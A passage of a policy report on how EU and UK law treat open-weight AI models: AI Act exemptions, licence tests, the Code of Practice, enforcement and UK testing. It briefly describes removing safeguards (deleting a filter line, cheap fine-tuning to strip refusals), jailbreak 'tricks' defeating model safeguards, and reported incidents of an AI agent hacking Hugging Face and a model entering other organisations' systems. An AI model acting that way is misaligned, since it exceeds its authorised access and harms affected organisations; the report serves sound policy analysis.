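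A company that sells a closed spam filter has hardly any duties under the Act, because spam filtering is neither banned nor high-risk and Article 50 doesn't cover it. If the company releases the filter as open source instead, the Act doesn't apply at all, but this spares the company little more than the Article 4 duty to promote AI literacy among its staff, which legislators weakened in 2026. A provider may gain slightly more if its system belongs to a listed high-risk field but poses no significant risk itself. The provider of such a system has to register it in an EU database if it is closed, but Article 2(12), read literally, removes that duty if it is open source.

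An open-source program that ranks job applicants is not exempt, because its licence makes no difference to an applicant it wrongly rejects. This rule is sensible for harm that comes from a particular use.

Article 25(4) has a more useful exemption for people who publish software components. A supplier whose component goes into a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give the system's provider information and technical help. People who publish open-source tools are exempt, so the author of a free programming library does not need a written agreement with every medical-device company that uses it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* attributes the Act's open-source exemptions to the value of open source for research, innovation and economic growth.

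### The new ban on sexual images

Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 2(12), as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They did add a ban to Article 5, which also applies to open-source systems, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. NTIA had found in 2024 that open models clearly increased both harms.

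The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if their providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Under Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), safeguards should account for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Users could remove Stable Diffusion's filter by deleting one line of code, which would hardly count as a significant modification. A provider that releases an open image generator therefore probably needs a stronger safeguard, such as removing sexual images from the training data.

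Someone could still fine-tune the model to restore the ability, and the original provider would have a good argument that this was a significant modification. According to the recital, when people get around safeguards, the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, for example as open source. It is also unclear whether the ban covers weights published without software to run them, because it applies to systems and weights alone are only a model.

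The ban has no compute threshold, unlike the model rules described below, so it can apply to small image generators, which the American order's definition did not cover.

### Open-source models

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt the developers of some open-source models from three duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The table shows how the exemption changes developers' duties.

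| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Either kind, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
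| Cooperate with the Commission and national authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meet the safety duties of Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which follows the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no change to the exemption in that article.

Recitals 102 to 104 explain the exemptions. Under recital 102, a model counts as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. A licence can be free and open-source even if it requires users to credit the original developer or to share their own versions on similar terms. Under recital 103, the exemptions do not cover components that a developer sells or otherwise makes money from, for example through paid technical support. Posting a model on an open repository does not count as making money from it.

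The two remaining disclosure duties concern data. They remain because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, releasing a model does not necessarily reveal what was in its training data or whether the developer respected copyright. Legislators therefore let publication replace documentation where they thought it gave people the same information.

That reasoning is only partly right, because the technical documentation must describe how the developer tested the model and what the tests found, and nobody can learn this from the weights either. Outsiders can run their own tests, but those will not show what the developer knew before release. For a model just below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer's own results might be the most useful information for a regulator.

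The exemption from appointing a representative also weakens the remaining duties. A representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. A Chinese company with an exempt model still needs a copyright policy for the European market, but it doesn't have to name anyone in Europe to answer questions about that policy.

The open-source exemptions mostly help companies that publish weights as part of their business. Much of the work of hobbyists and academics is already outside the Act, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

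### Where the exemptions end

None of the three model exemptions applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so it can be higher than the usual estimate from parameters and tokens.

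The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. It can also designate a model below it, using criteria that include the model's autonomy, the quality of its training data and its number of users. The user criterion is hard to apply to open-weight models. The Act presumes that a model has a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but people who download weights often do not register with the developer.

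A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. It may argue at the same time that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties apply to open-source models too. Article 55 lists them:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
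- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

A developer can evaluate an open model before release as thoroughly as a closed one. The other duties become harder to meet after release because the developer cannot monitor or secure other people's copies.

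Legislators acknowledged this in recital 112, where they call early notification especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because "necessary measures to ensure compliance" may be more difficult to implement after the release. This is a mild form of the irreversibility argument. Recital 110 also lists release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk. Yet the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP for both open and closed models, and Article 55 has no separate rule for developers that intend to publish their weights.

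### Llama 3.1 under EU and US law

Meta published Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, nine days before the AI Act entered into force, in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training the largest took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the Act's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 in Biden's executive order.

| Version | Estimated training compute | Under the EU Act | Under the 2023 US order |
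|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Exemptions available if the licence qualifies | Too small to report |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Exemptions available if the licence qualifies | Too small to report |
| 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to have systemic risk, so no exemptions | Too small to report |

Training a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token. Meta's model therefore passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion of its 15.6 trillion training tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. Meta would have known this in advance from its plans. Under the Act's notification rule, a company in the same position today would have to tell the Commission around the time it settled its training plans, months before anyone could download the weights. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

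If Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version for the first time today, it would have all the duties in the last column of the earlier table, regardless of the model's licence. It would have to document the model, test it adversarially, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents. The US order would not have required Meta to report its test results on this model. Neither the Act nor the order would have required Meta to get approval before posting the weights.

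Llama 3.1 was already on the market when the duties for models began on 2 August 2025, so Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta may also be able to challenge the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming mainly from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", and by 2027 a model from 2024 will be far behind them.

### How legislators reached the compromise

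European Sources Online lists the Act's main legislative dates, from December 2022, when the member states' governments agreed their position in the Council, to the Act's publication in July 2024. The treatment of open models changed most in the second half of 2023.

The European Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, exempted open-source components unless they formed part of a high-risk, banned or transparency-regulated system. It expressly denied this exemption to foundation models, its term for large general models. Before release, the developer of any foundation model would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document those that remained and register the model in an EU database. These duties applied whether the developer sold access or gave the weights away. Parliament's text had no compute threshold, so a small company with a modest open model would have faced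 most of the same requirements as OpenAI.

Parliament treated openness in software components as a public good but took a precautionary approach to foundation models. Developers had to act before release, even if nobody had shown that publishing a particular model would add risk. That summer, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other supporters of open development asked for duties proportionate to a project's size and resources.

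In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, and proposed codes of conduct for model developers. Under these codes, developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first.

Two young companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had much to gain from this position. Mistral had released its first open-weight model that September, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha sold AI to businesses and public authorities. Both lobbied for rules on applications rather than models, and argued that heavy obligations would hold back European firms competing with much richer American ones.

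The three governments were mainly thinking about national advantage. Their paper did not single out open models for protection, and a rule that exempted only open weights would have done little for Aleph Alpha, whose main models were closed. Mistral could also appeal to the benefits of openness, but its interests changed quickly. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, it announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model, Mistral Large, whose weights it kept private. Some members of Parliament complained that a company they had heard described as Europe's open alternative was now working with a large American company.

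Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. They kept binding duties for models, which the three governments had opposed, but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk. They gave open-source models without systemic risk the exemptions that Parliament had refused. The Commission said at the time that the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so no well-known open model fell into that category. Mistral's first model, with about 7 billion parameters, would have needed more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

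The result clearly suited Mistral, but it is hard to say how much its lobbying achieved. Hugging Face and its allies had also wanted lighter rules for small open projects, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha did not get their main demand, that the Act not regulate models.

The compromise treated openness as a public good for most models but took a precautionary approach to the strongest. It gave little weight to marginal risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls under the presumption of systemic risk even if equally capable weights are already online, whereas the American export rule would have raised its threshold to match the best published model. The European approach avoids letting small increases in risk add up over many releases. But it can impose heavy duties on a model that adds hardly any danger, unless the Commission updates the threshold or accepts the developer's argument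 for an exception.

### Criticisms from both sides

Some lawyers and developers think the exemptions are too narrow. The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception for systems "surprisingly limited". Margaret Hartnett, co-founder of Progressio AI, wrote before the Act entered into force that its treatment of open-source systems had caused particular confusion and concern. This is partly because developers must work out how risky a system is, as well as check its licence, to know whether the Act covers them. That complaint is fair, but widening the exception would let companies avoid the rules on hiring tools or medical devices by publishing their code.

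The exemption's narrow scope matters more for models. A non-profit group that trained a fully open model with more than 10^25 FLOP would have the same Article 55 duties as Google, with far fewer staff to meet them. But few non-profits can afford such a training run, and a dangerous model is no safer because its developer is small.

There are also good reasons to think the exemptions are too wide. As training methods improve, a dangerous open model may eventually take less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but if it discovered the danger only after release, the weights would already be public. The EU rules also have no equivalent of the US order's lower threshold for biological models, and a specialised DNA model like Evo probably does not count as general-purpose anyway.

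The exemption can also shift work to companies that build on open models. A start-up that makes a hiring tool must document the whole system because it is high-risk. The developer of a closed model has to supply information to help the start-up comply, but the developer of an exempt open model has to give it only the public usage information, so the start-up may have to run the missing tests itself.

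Another objection is that the Act gives exemptions to models that are only partly open. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, finds that the Act's wording reflects a narrow interpretation of open source for AI. Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the Act does not require developers to share their training software or data. A company can therefore publish its weights with a description of the architecture and instructions for use, under a suitable licence, and receive the same exemptions as EleutherAI, which has also published its data and code.

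Every general-purpose model needs a training-data summary, which narrows this gap a little. But legislators wanted the summary to be broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. It might list the main datasets and describe the other sources in a few paragraphs. That would help a publisher find out whether a developer had used its archive, but would not let a researcher rebuild the model.

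## Applying the EU rules: licences, safety duties and enforcement

The AI Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but it leaves room for dispute about which licences qualify, and its articles don't settle when someone who alters a model takes on its developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) addressed both questions two weeks before the duties for models began on 2 August 2025. Eight days before the guidelines came out, independent experts had delivered a voluntary code of practice describing how developers of the strongest models could meet their safety duties. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces the rules for models and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

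### Which models count

The Commission set its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP because this is the typical amount of compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual formula for training compute, a model of that size reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, falls just below it at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

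The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indicator. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. The Commission had proposed a lower figure but raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academics and non-profits who had trained them purely for research.

The counting rules matter more near 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Developers must count the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, but when they distil a model (train it to imitate a larger one), they need not count the larger model's training. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it private and publish a distilled version that stays below the threshold. The published model would normally be weaker than the larger one, but stronger than expected for its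 training compute.

### What makes a licence open source

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the only conditions it may set are credit and sharing on similar terms. The guidelines also let the developer verify users before download, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. This check resembles structured access but offers little control, because the licence lets a verified user post a copy for everybody else.

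The guidelines are less consistent about restrictions on use. They state that a licence may restrict use only to require attribution and sharing on similar terms, but a few paragraphs later they also allow terms that prohibit uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. Those terms must be proportionate and must not single out particular groups. The traditional definition of open-source software does not allow such restrictions.

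A developer that charges for the model also loses the exemption. The Commission counts several less obvious arrangements as payment:

- free use for academics but a fee for businesses
- paid support without which the model doesn't work
- hosting the model only on the developer's own site, if users must pay or see paid advertisements
- collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless the developer uses it strictly for security and gains nothing commercially

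A company may offer optional paid services or a premium version with extra features, so it can presumably sell access to its own hosted copy as long as the weights remain free. It must also publish enough about the model's inputs, outputs, abilities and limits for others to build the model into their products.

### Three licences

The guidelines don't name any real licence, but their examples settle most cases.

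| Licence and model | Main terms | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| MIT licence, DeepSeek-R1 | Any use, including commercial, if the copyright notice stays | Qualifies |
| Llama 3.1 Community License, Llama 3.1 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence | Does not qualify |
| Mistral Research License, Mistral Large 2 | Research and non-commercial use only; businesses need a commercial licence | Does not qualify |

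The exemption can cover even DeepSeek-R1, which Tse and colleagues chose as their example of growing misuse risk. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Unless later training tripled that total or the Commission designates R1 individually, DeepSeek doesn't have to document its tests or appoint a representative in Europe.

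Meta's licence does not qualify for the exemptions, even for the version with 8 billion parameters, because the guidelines list limits on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence. This applies even though only a handful of companies are large enough to exceed Meta's limit. The licence's bans on dangerous uses might be acceptable as safety terms. Mistral's research licence is disqualified both because it limits commercial use and because it requires businesses to get a separate licence.

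The licence test measures how freely others, including competitors, can use a model. It doesn't assess the harm the model could do if misused. Failing the test has only minor consequences, since Meta and Mistral can still publish the weights if they write the documentation.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider under the Act only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and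 a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

The new provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

Hardly anyone who removes a model's safeguards will come near this threshold. Fine-tuning the largest Llama 3.1 model on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or about one 50-millionth of the threshold. The Commission could argue that removing a strong model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computation that takes. But thousands of such modified models are already in circulation, and the Commission would struggle to identify many of the people who made them.

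The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. It follows that the developer should foresee small ones, so the company that publishes the weights is mostly responsible for removable safeguards.

### The Code of Practice: assessment before release

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs must complete a written safety framework at least two weeks before putting such a model on the market. It then assesses at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines capability levels and decides what it would need to do at each one. It may release the model only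 if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

That margin must allow for people bypassing or disabling the safeguards. The testers must also be as skilled as likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, and must check whether safeguards survive fine-tuning if the decision depends on those safeguards. A company planning to publish weights should therefore assess the model roughly as if it never refused requests. California's SB 1047 would have had a similar effect, but here each signatory sets its own limit for acceptable risk.

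If the assessment later proves wrong, an open-weight developer can take down its own copy, warn users and hold back the next version, but the Code's references to withdrawal and recall have little effect on copies already on other people's machines. The Code addresses this problem before release by requiring safeguards that suit the "release and distribution strategy". One example it gives is to stage access by not publishing the weights at first, but developers may decline to follow it.

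The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, doesn't approve releases in advance. A signatory must send it a report justifying the release by the time the model goes on the market. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and promptly sends a shorter version. That delay is tolerable for a model behind an interface, but if the weights are open, officials might read the test results after thousands of people have downloaded the model. Officials should at least know that the model is coming, because of the Act's early notification rule.

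### Guarding weights until release

Signatories must also protect unreleased weights against theft. They have to keep a register of every copy, encrypt the files, limit which staff can access them and run background checks on those staff. At a minimum, they should plan for theft attempts by insiders and by an outside team of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

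This duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. For an open-weight developer, it applies while the company is still deciding whether publication is safe. A theft before then would take that decision away from the company, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

The Code waives the duty to guard a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reads the exemption the same way in its template for a safety framework. The exemption resembles the one in the American export rule, but it depends on what models can do rather than how much computation was used to train them. It has the same side effect, since a stronger open model from anywhere ends the duty to guard weaker closed ones under this part of the Code.

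### Monitoring and outside testing

After release, signatories must keep gathering information about what their model can do and how people use it. This is hardest for open-weight developers, because they cannot monitor private copies. They can still collect complaints, pay people for reporting flaws, support academic studies, and search forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. The Code lists these methods as examples and does not require logging.

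The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are short. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But each deadline runs from when the company learns of the model's involvement. It may never learn of it if criminals run a private copy, and it can report only what it knows. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents in police reports, the press and research papers, which helps after a public disaster but is unlikely to uncover an intrusion that was not publicised.

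Outside testing is easier with open weights. Before release, a signatory must normally have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified. After release, the signatory must give a suitable number of outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one way to provide access under the Code. The Code also forbids retaliation against researchers who follow its rules, and normally limits any delay in publishing their findings to 30 business days. Researchers with their own copy depend much less on these protections. To study a version without safeguards, they must still get it from the developer if it is unpublished, or remove the safeguards themselves.

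### Who signed

The European Commission listed 21 companies and organisations as full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of them publish model weights. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The company supported that chapter but said other requirements were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach.

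PPC Land reported when the guidelines came out that Meta had refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. The Code is indeed more detailed than the Act, but that detail also helps signatories, because the Act only requires a developer to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories either, so the list does not include the companies behind the strongest open models of 2026.

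Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove any legal duty. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and the Commission has warned that non-signatories may face more requests for information and model access. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code, and may receive lower fines if they break the law. Signing matters less for small open models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the Transparency chapter, which covers documentation, excludes free and open-source models without systemic risk.

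### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year, the Commission could not punish breaches of the rules on models. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In a serious case, the Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the market.

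The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October. The Commission hasn't published the companies' names, and a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

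The requests about training data are the most likely to reach open-weight developers, because the Act requires a training-data summary whatever a model's licence. The safety requests have so far drawn attention mainly for closed models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links them to incidents that summer in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, and legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November. It does not appear to have announced any action against a named open-weight model by then.

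Limited staff may be one reason. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and by October the Commission was being criticised within the EU for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). When a model's weights are open, officials can download and test it without the developer's cooperation, but they still need that cooperation to learn what the developer knew before release.

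The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, changed little for open models. It postponed most rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the duties for general-purpose models as already in force and describes stronger enforcement tools. Mondaq describes what appears to be one of these tools, a power to inspect premises and interview people when the same company built both an AI system and the model inside it. A start-up that builds a product on somebody else's open weights will usually answer to its national authority.

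### Developers outside the EU

Under the guidelines, a company places a model on the European market when it first uploads the weights to a public site from which Europeans can download them. The company is the provider, not the site that hosts the file. A company that supplies a model only outside Europe can also become the provider if a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU.

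A developer can avoid the duties of a provider under the EU rules by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution terms. A customer who brings the model to Europe then becomes its provider and has to document a model it did not train. The customer probably couldn't claim the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes Europeans doesn't give everyone the right to use the model. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can process images partly excludes the EU. It withholds rights from companies based there but allows people there to use finished products containing the models.

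Developers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not require them to retrain a model where they cannot undo past actions, or to recover training records if the effort would be disproportionate, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. DeepSeek could therefore bring R1 into line by publishing a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, without changing the model's weights.

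The Commission has more influence over a foreign company with European business to lose than over one that only posts model files online. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, and that European firms have moved to Chinese models partly because they can run them on their own hardware at low cost. Alibaba therefore has reason to answer the AI Office's questions. A developer with no office, customers or representative in Europe could ignore them, and the Commission might struggle to collect a fine. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but the guidelines describe such orders as measures for providers, so a European company already running its own copy might be able to keep using it.

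## UK frontier AI policy: government testing without a rule on release

Unlike the European Commission, the British government cannot order a developer to hand over a model for testing. Its main instrument is the AI Safety Institute, a state research body that tests models companies choose to share. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. British officials have written about the dangers of publishing weights several times since 2023, often in more practical detail than the American order. But no British law requires a developer to test a general-purpose model before release or to keep its weights private.

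### Early papers on open release

In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a white paper on AI regulation. Ministers thought the risk of an AI system depends mostly on how people use it, so they wanted existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five general principles to AI in their own fields. They considered it too early for special rules on foundation models. They noted that open-source models widen access to AI but can cause harm without adequate safeguards, and proposed no specific measures for them.

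The white paper raised the idea of requiring developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Officials recognised that such reports would be less useful if development became more open. A report would identify the company that trained a model, but anyone could obtain the weights once the company published them.

That October, before a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government published several papers on the most advanced models. One, by the Government Office for Science, described five ways AI might develop by 2030. In one scenario, developers release highly capable but unpredictable open models in the late 2020s, and misuse and accidents cause serious harm. Officials intended the scenarios for planning, not as forecasts. In a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, they gave reasons why companies might release unsafe models. They found that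 developers had little market incentive to add safeguards and no standard safety benchmarks to meet, as a House of Lords (2024) committee later noted.

### Practical guidance for developers

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the most detailed of the October papers, lists practices that leading developers could adopt. Officials classed open-sourcing as "irreversible deployment" and advised companies to release a model in small or reversible ways first. They explained that a developer cannot recall an open model and that users may remove its safeguards or give it new, dangerous abilities. They also said that the benefits to researchers, including those working on AI safety, may sometimes outweigh these risks.

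This is staged release, justified by the irreversibility argument. The government did not suggest how long the stages should last or which abilities should rule out publication. It also said that companies did not have to follow the document as policy.

Officials warned that some models could be dangerous even if they were never released, if the developer could not protect the weights from theft. They therefore advised companies to assess risks before training. They also advised them to track model versions, screen staff and log what people send to their systems, since some attacks rely on repeated queries.

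The section on misuse deals mainly with models that people reach through an interface, because most of its measures do not work on published weights. A company that publishes weights can try to enforce its licence but has few other options. Officials suggested stricter identity checks for more dangerous models. They also suggested that companies might offer fine-tuning or weaker filters only to verified users at established businesses, non-profits and universities.

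This is close to Shevlane's structured access, with some protection against abuse by the provider. Companies should not deny researchers access because they expect criticism, and customers who lose access should be able to appeal, though the company itself would decide.

Officials wanted outside evaluators to have much deeper access to models than customers have. They thought evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model and test a version without safeguards, since anyone who later obtained the weights could do the same. They also thought evaluators should normally work through a secure interface, because each downloaded copy adds to the risk of a leak.

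The government also asked seven companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and all seven did. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, they included Meta, which was already publishing model weights.

### The February 2024 response

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper, devotes more space to general models. Ministers still preferred to regulate uses of AI in most cases. But they accepted that a business using a powerful model might be unable to find or fix the model's faults, so new duties for the developer might work better. They expected every country to need binding rules eventually, and suggested using both training compute and tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models to cover.

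Ministers wrote that open release had been beneficial overall for innovation, transparency and accountability. They also saw "an emerging consensus" on the need to explore testing and risk assessment before the most powerful models are released, openly or otherwise. The results could affect which release options a developer had. Their questions for future policy included whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release, how to set the thresholds and what harm the controls might do.

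The government set demanding conditions for legislation. It would have to conclude that existing measures were no longer adequate, that not all companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and that existing legal powers could not reduce the risks. It would also need a targeted remedy that did not unduly dampen innovation or competition. These conditions favour waiting, which is riskier with open models than with closed ones because a new law cannot recall weights already published.

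Ministers also noted that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more companies built highly capable systems. They promised to consult experts on open release that summer and to publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year. The Conservative government lost the general election in July 2024, before the update was due.

### Competition and the House of Lords

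The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated openness as a question of market power. Its first report on foundation models, in September 2023, proposed principles for a healthy market, including a lasting variety of business models, both open and closed. In April 2024 it warned that a few large technology firms were involved in more than 90 partnerships and investments across the industry. An open model gives a start-up an alternative to depending on one of those firms. The CMA did not assess whether publishing a particular model would be safe.

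The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered competition and security together in its February 2024 report on large language models. The committee observed that witnesses argued partly from their own interests. Microsoft and Google supported open technology in general but wanted more safeguards on powerful models. Stability AI, which published its models, asked the government to make open innovation an explicit aim. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that later opposed SB 1047, warned that large companies might use speculative risks to shut out competitors.

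Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the government would strongly favour open models if they could be frozen in their current state. He was concerned that the next generation might help malicious people.

The committee already had some evidence of misuse. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, users reportedly evaded takedown notices and, within two weeks, turned it into chatbots that produced hate speech. Offenders could also make child sexual abuse material undetected by running image generators on their own computers. The committee found a "credible security risk" in the rapid spread of highly capable open models. It did not think closed models were a complete answer, since spies, hackers and disgruntled employees can steal the weights.

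The committee concluded that banning open models entirely would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. The Royal Academy of Engineering had pointed out that overseas sites would host many of the models, making them hard to regulate. The committee recommended making market competition an explicit policy objective, favouring neither open nor closed models, and avoiding rules that would stifle providers of low-risk open models.

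It wanted AISI to find ways to identify and track models after release, and to review how far it is safe to publish the weights, code and training data of some types of model. Tracking is the harder task, and researchers were only beginning to develop identifying marks for models. AISI has since discussed methods for tracing AI-generated content, including content from open-weight models, but not all developers have adopted them. Even reliable tracing would help only after someone had used the model.

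The Lords Communications Committee judged that AI was unlikely to cause a disaster killing thousands of people in Britain within three years, but it could not rule one out, partly because open models were spreading and nobody had agreed on warning signs. The UK government's *Government Response* (2024) accepted that language models could change society as much as the internet had. In May the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, called for more action on copyright and market competition, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

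### The access promised at Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. A smaller group of governments and companies also supported government testing of new models before and after release. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and also Meta and Mistral AI, which published model weights. China signed the declaration but did not join the group that backed testing, and Chinese companies later produced many of the strongest open models.

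The UK government described the companies' promise as "priority access" for AISI, which does not specify whether AISI would see every model before release, how long it would have, or whether it could test versions without safeguards. The government also said that AISI was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. If AISI found a dangerous ability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the government's existing bodies. Its remit covered both open and closed models.

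AISI was slow to get access to unreleased models. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet provided any for testing, and that Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. The next month, AISI published test results for five unnamed models that were already public. Several could answer chemistry and biology questions at an expert level, and simple tricks could defeat the safeguards on all five.

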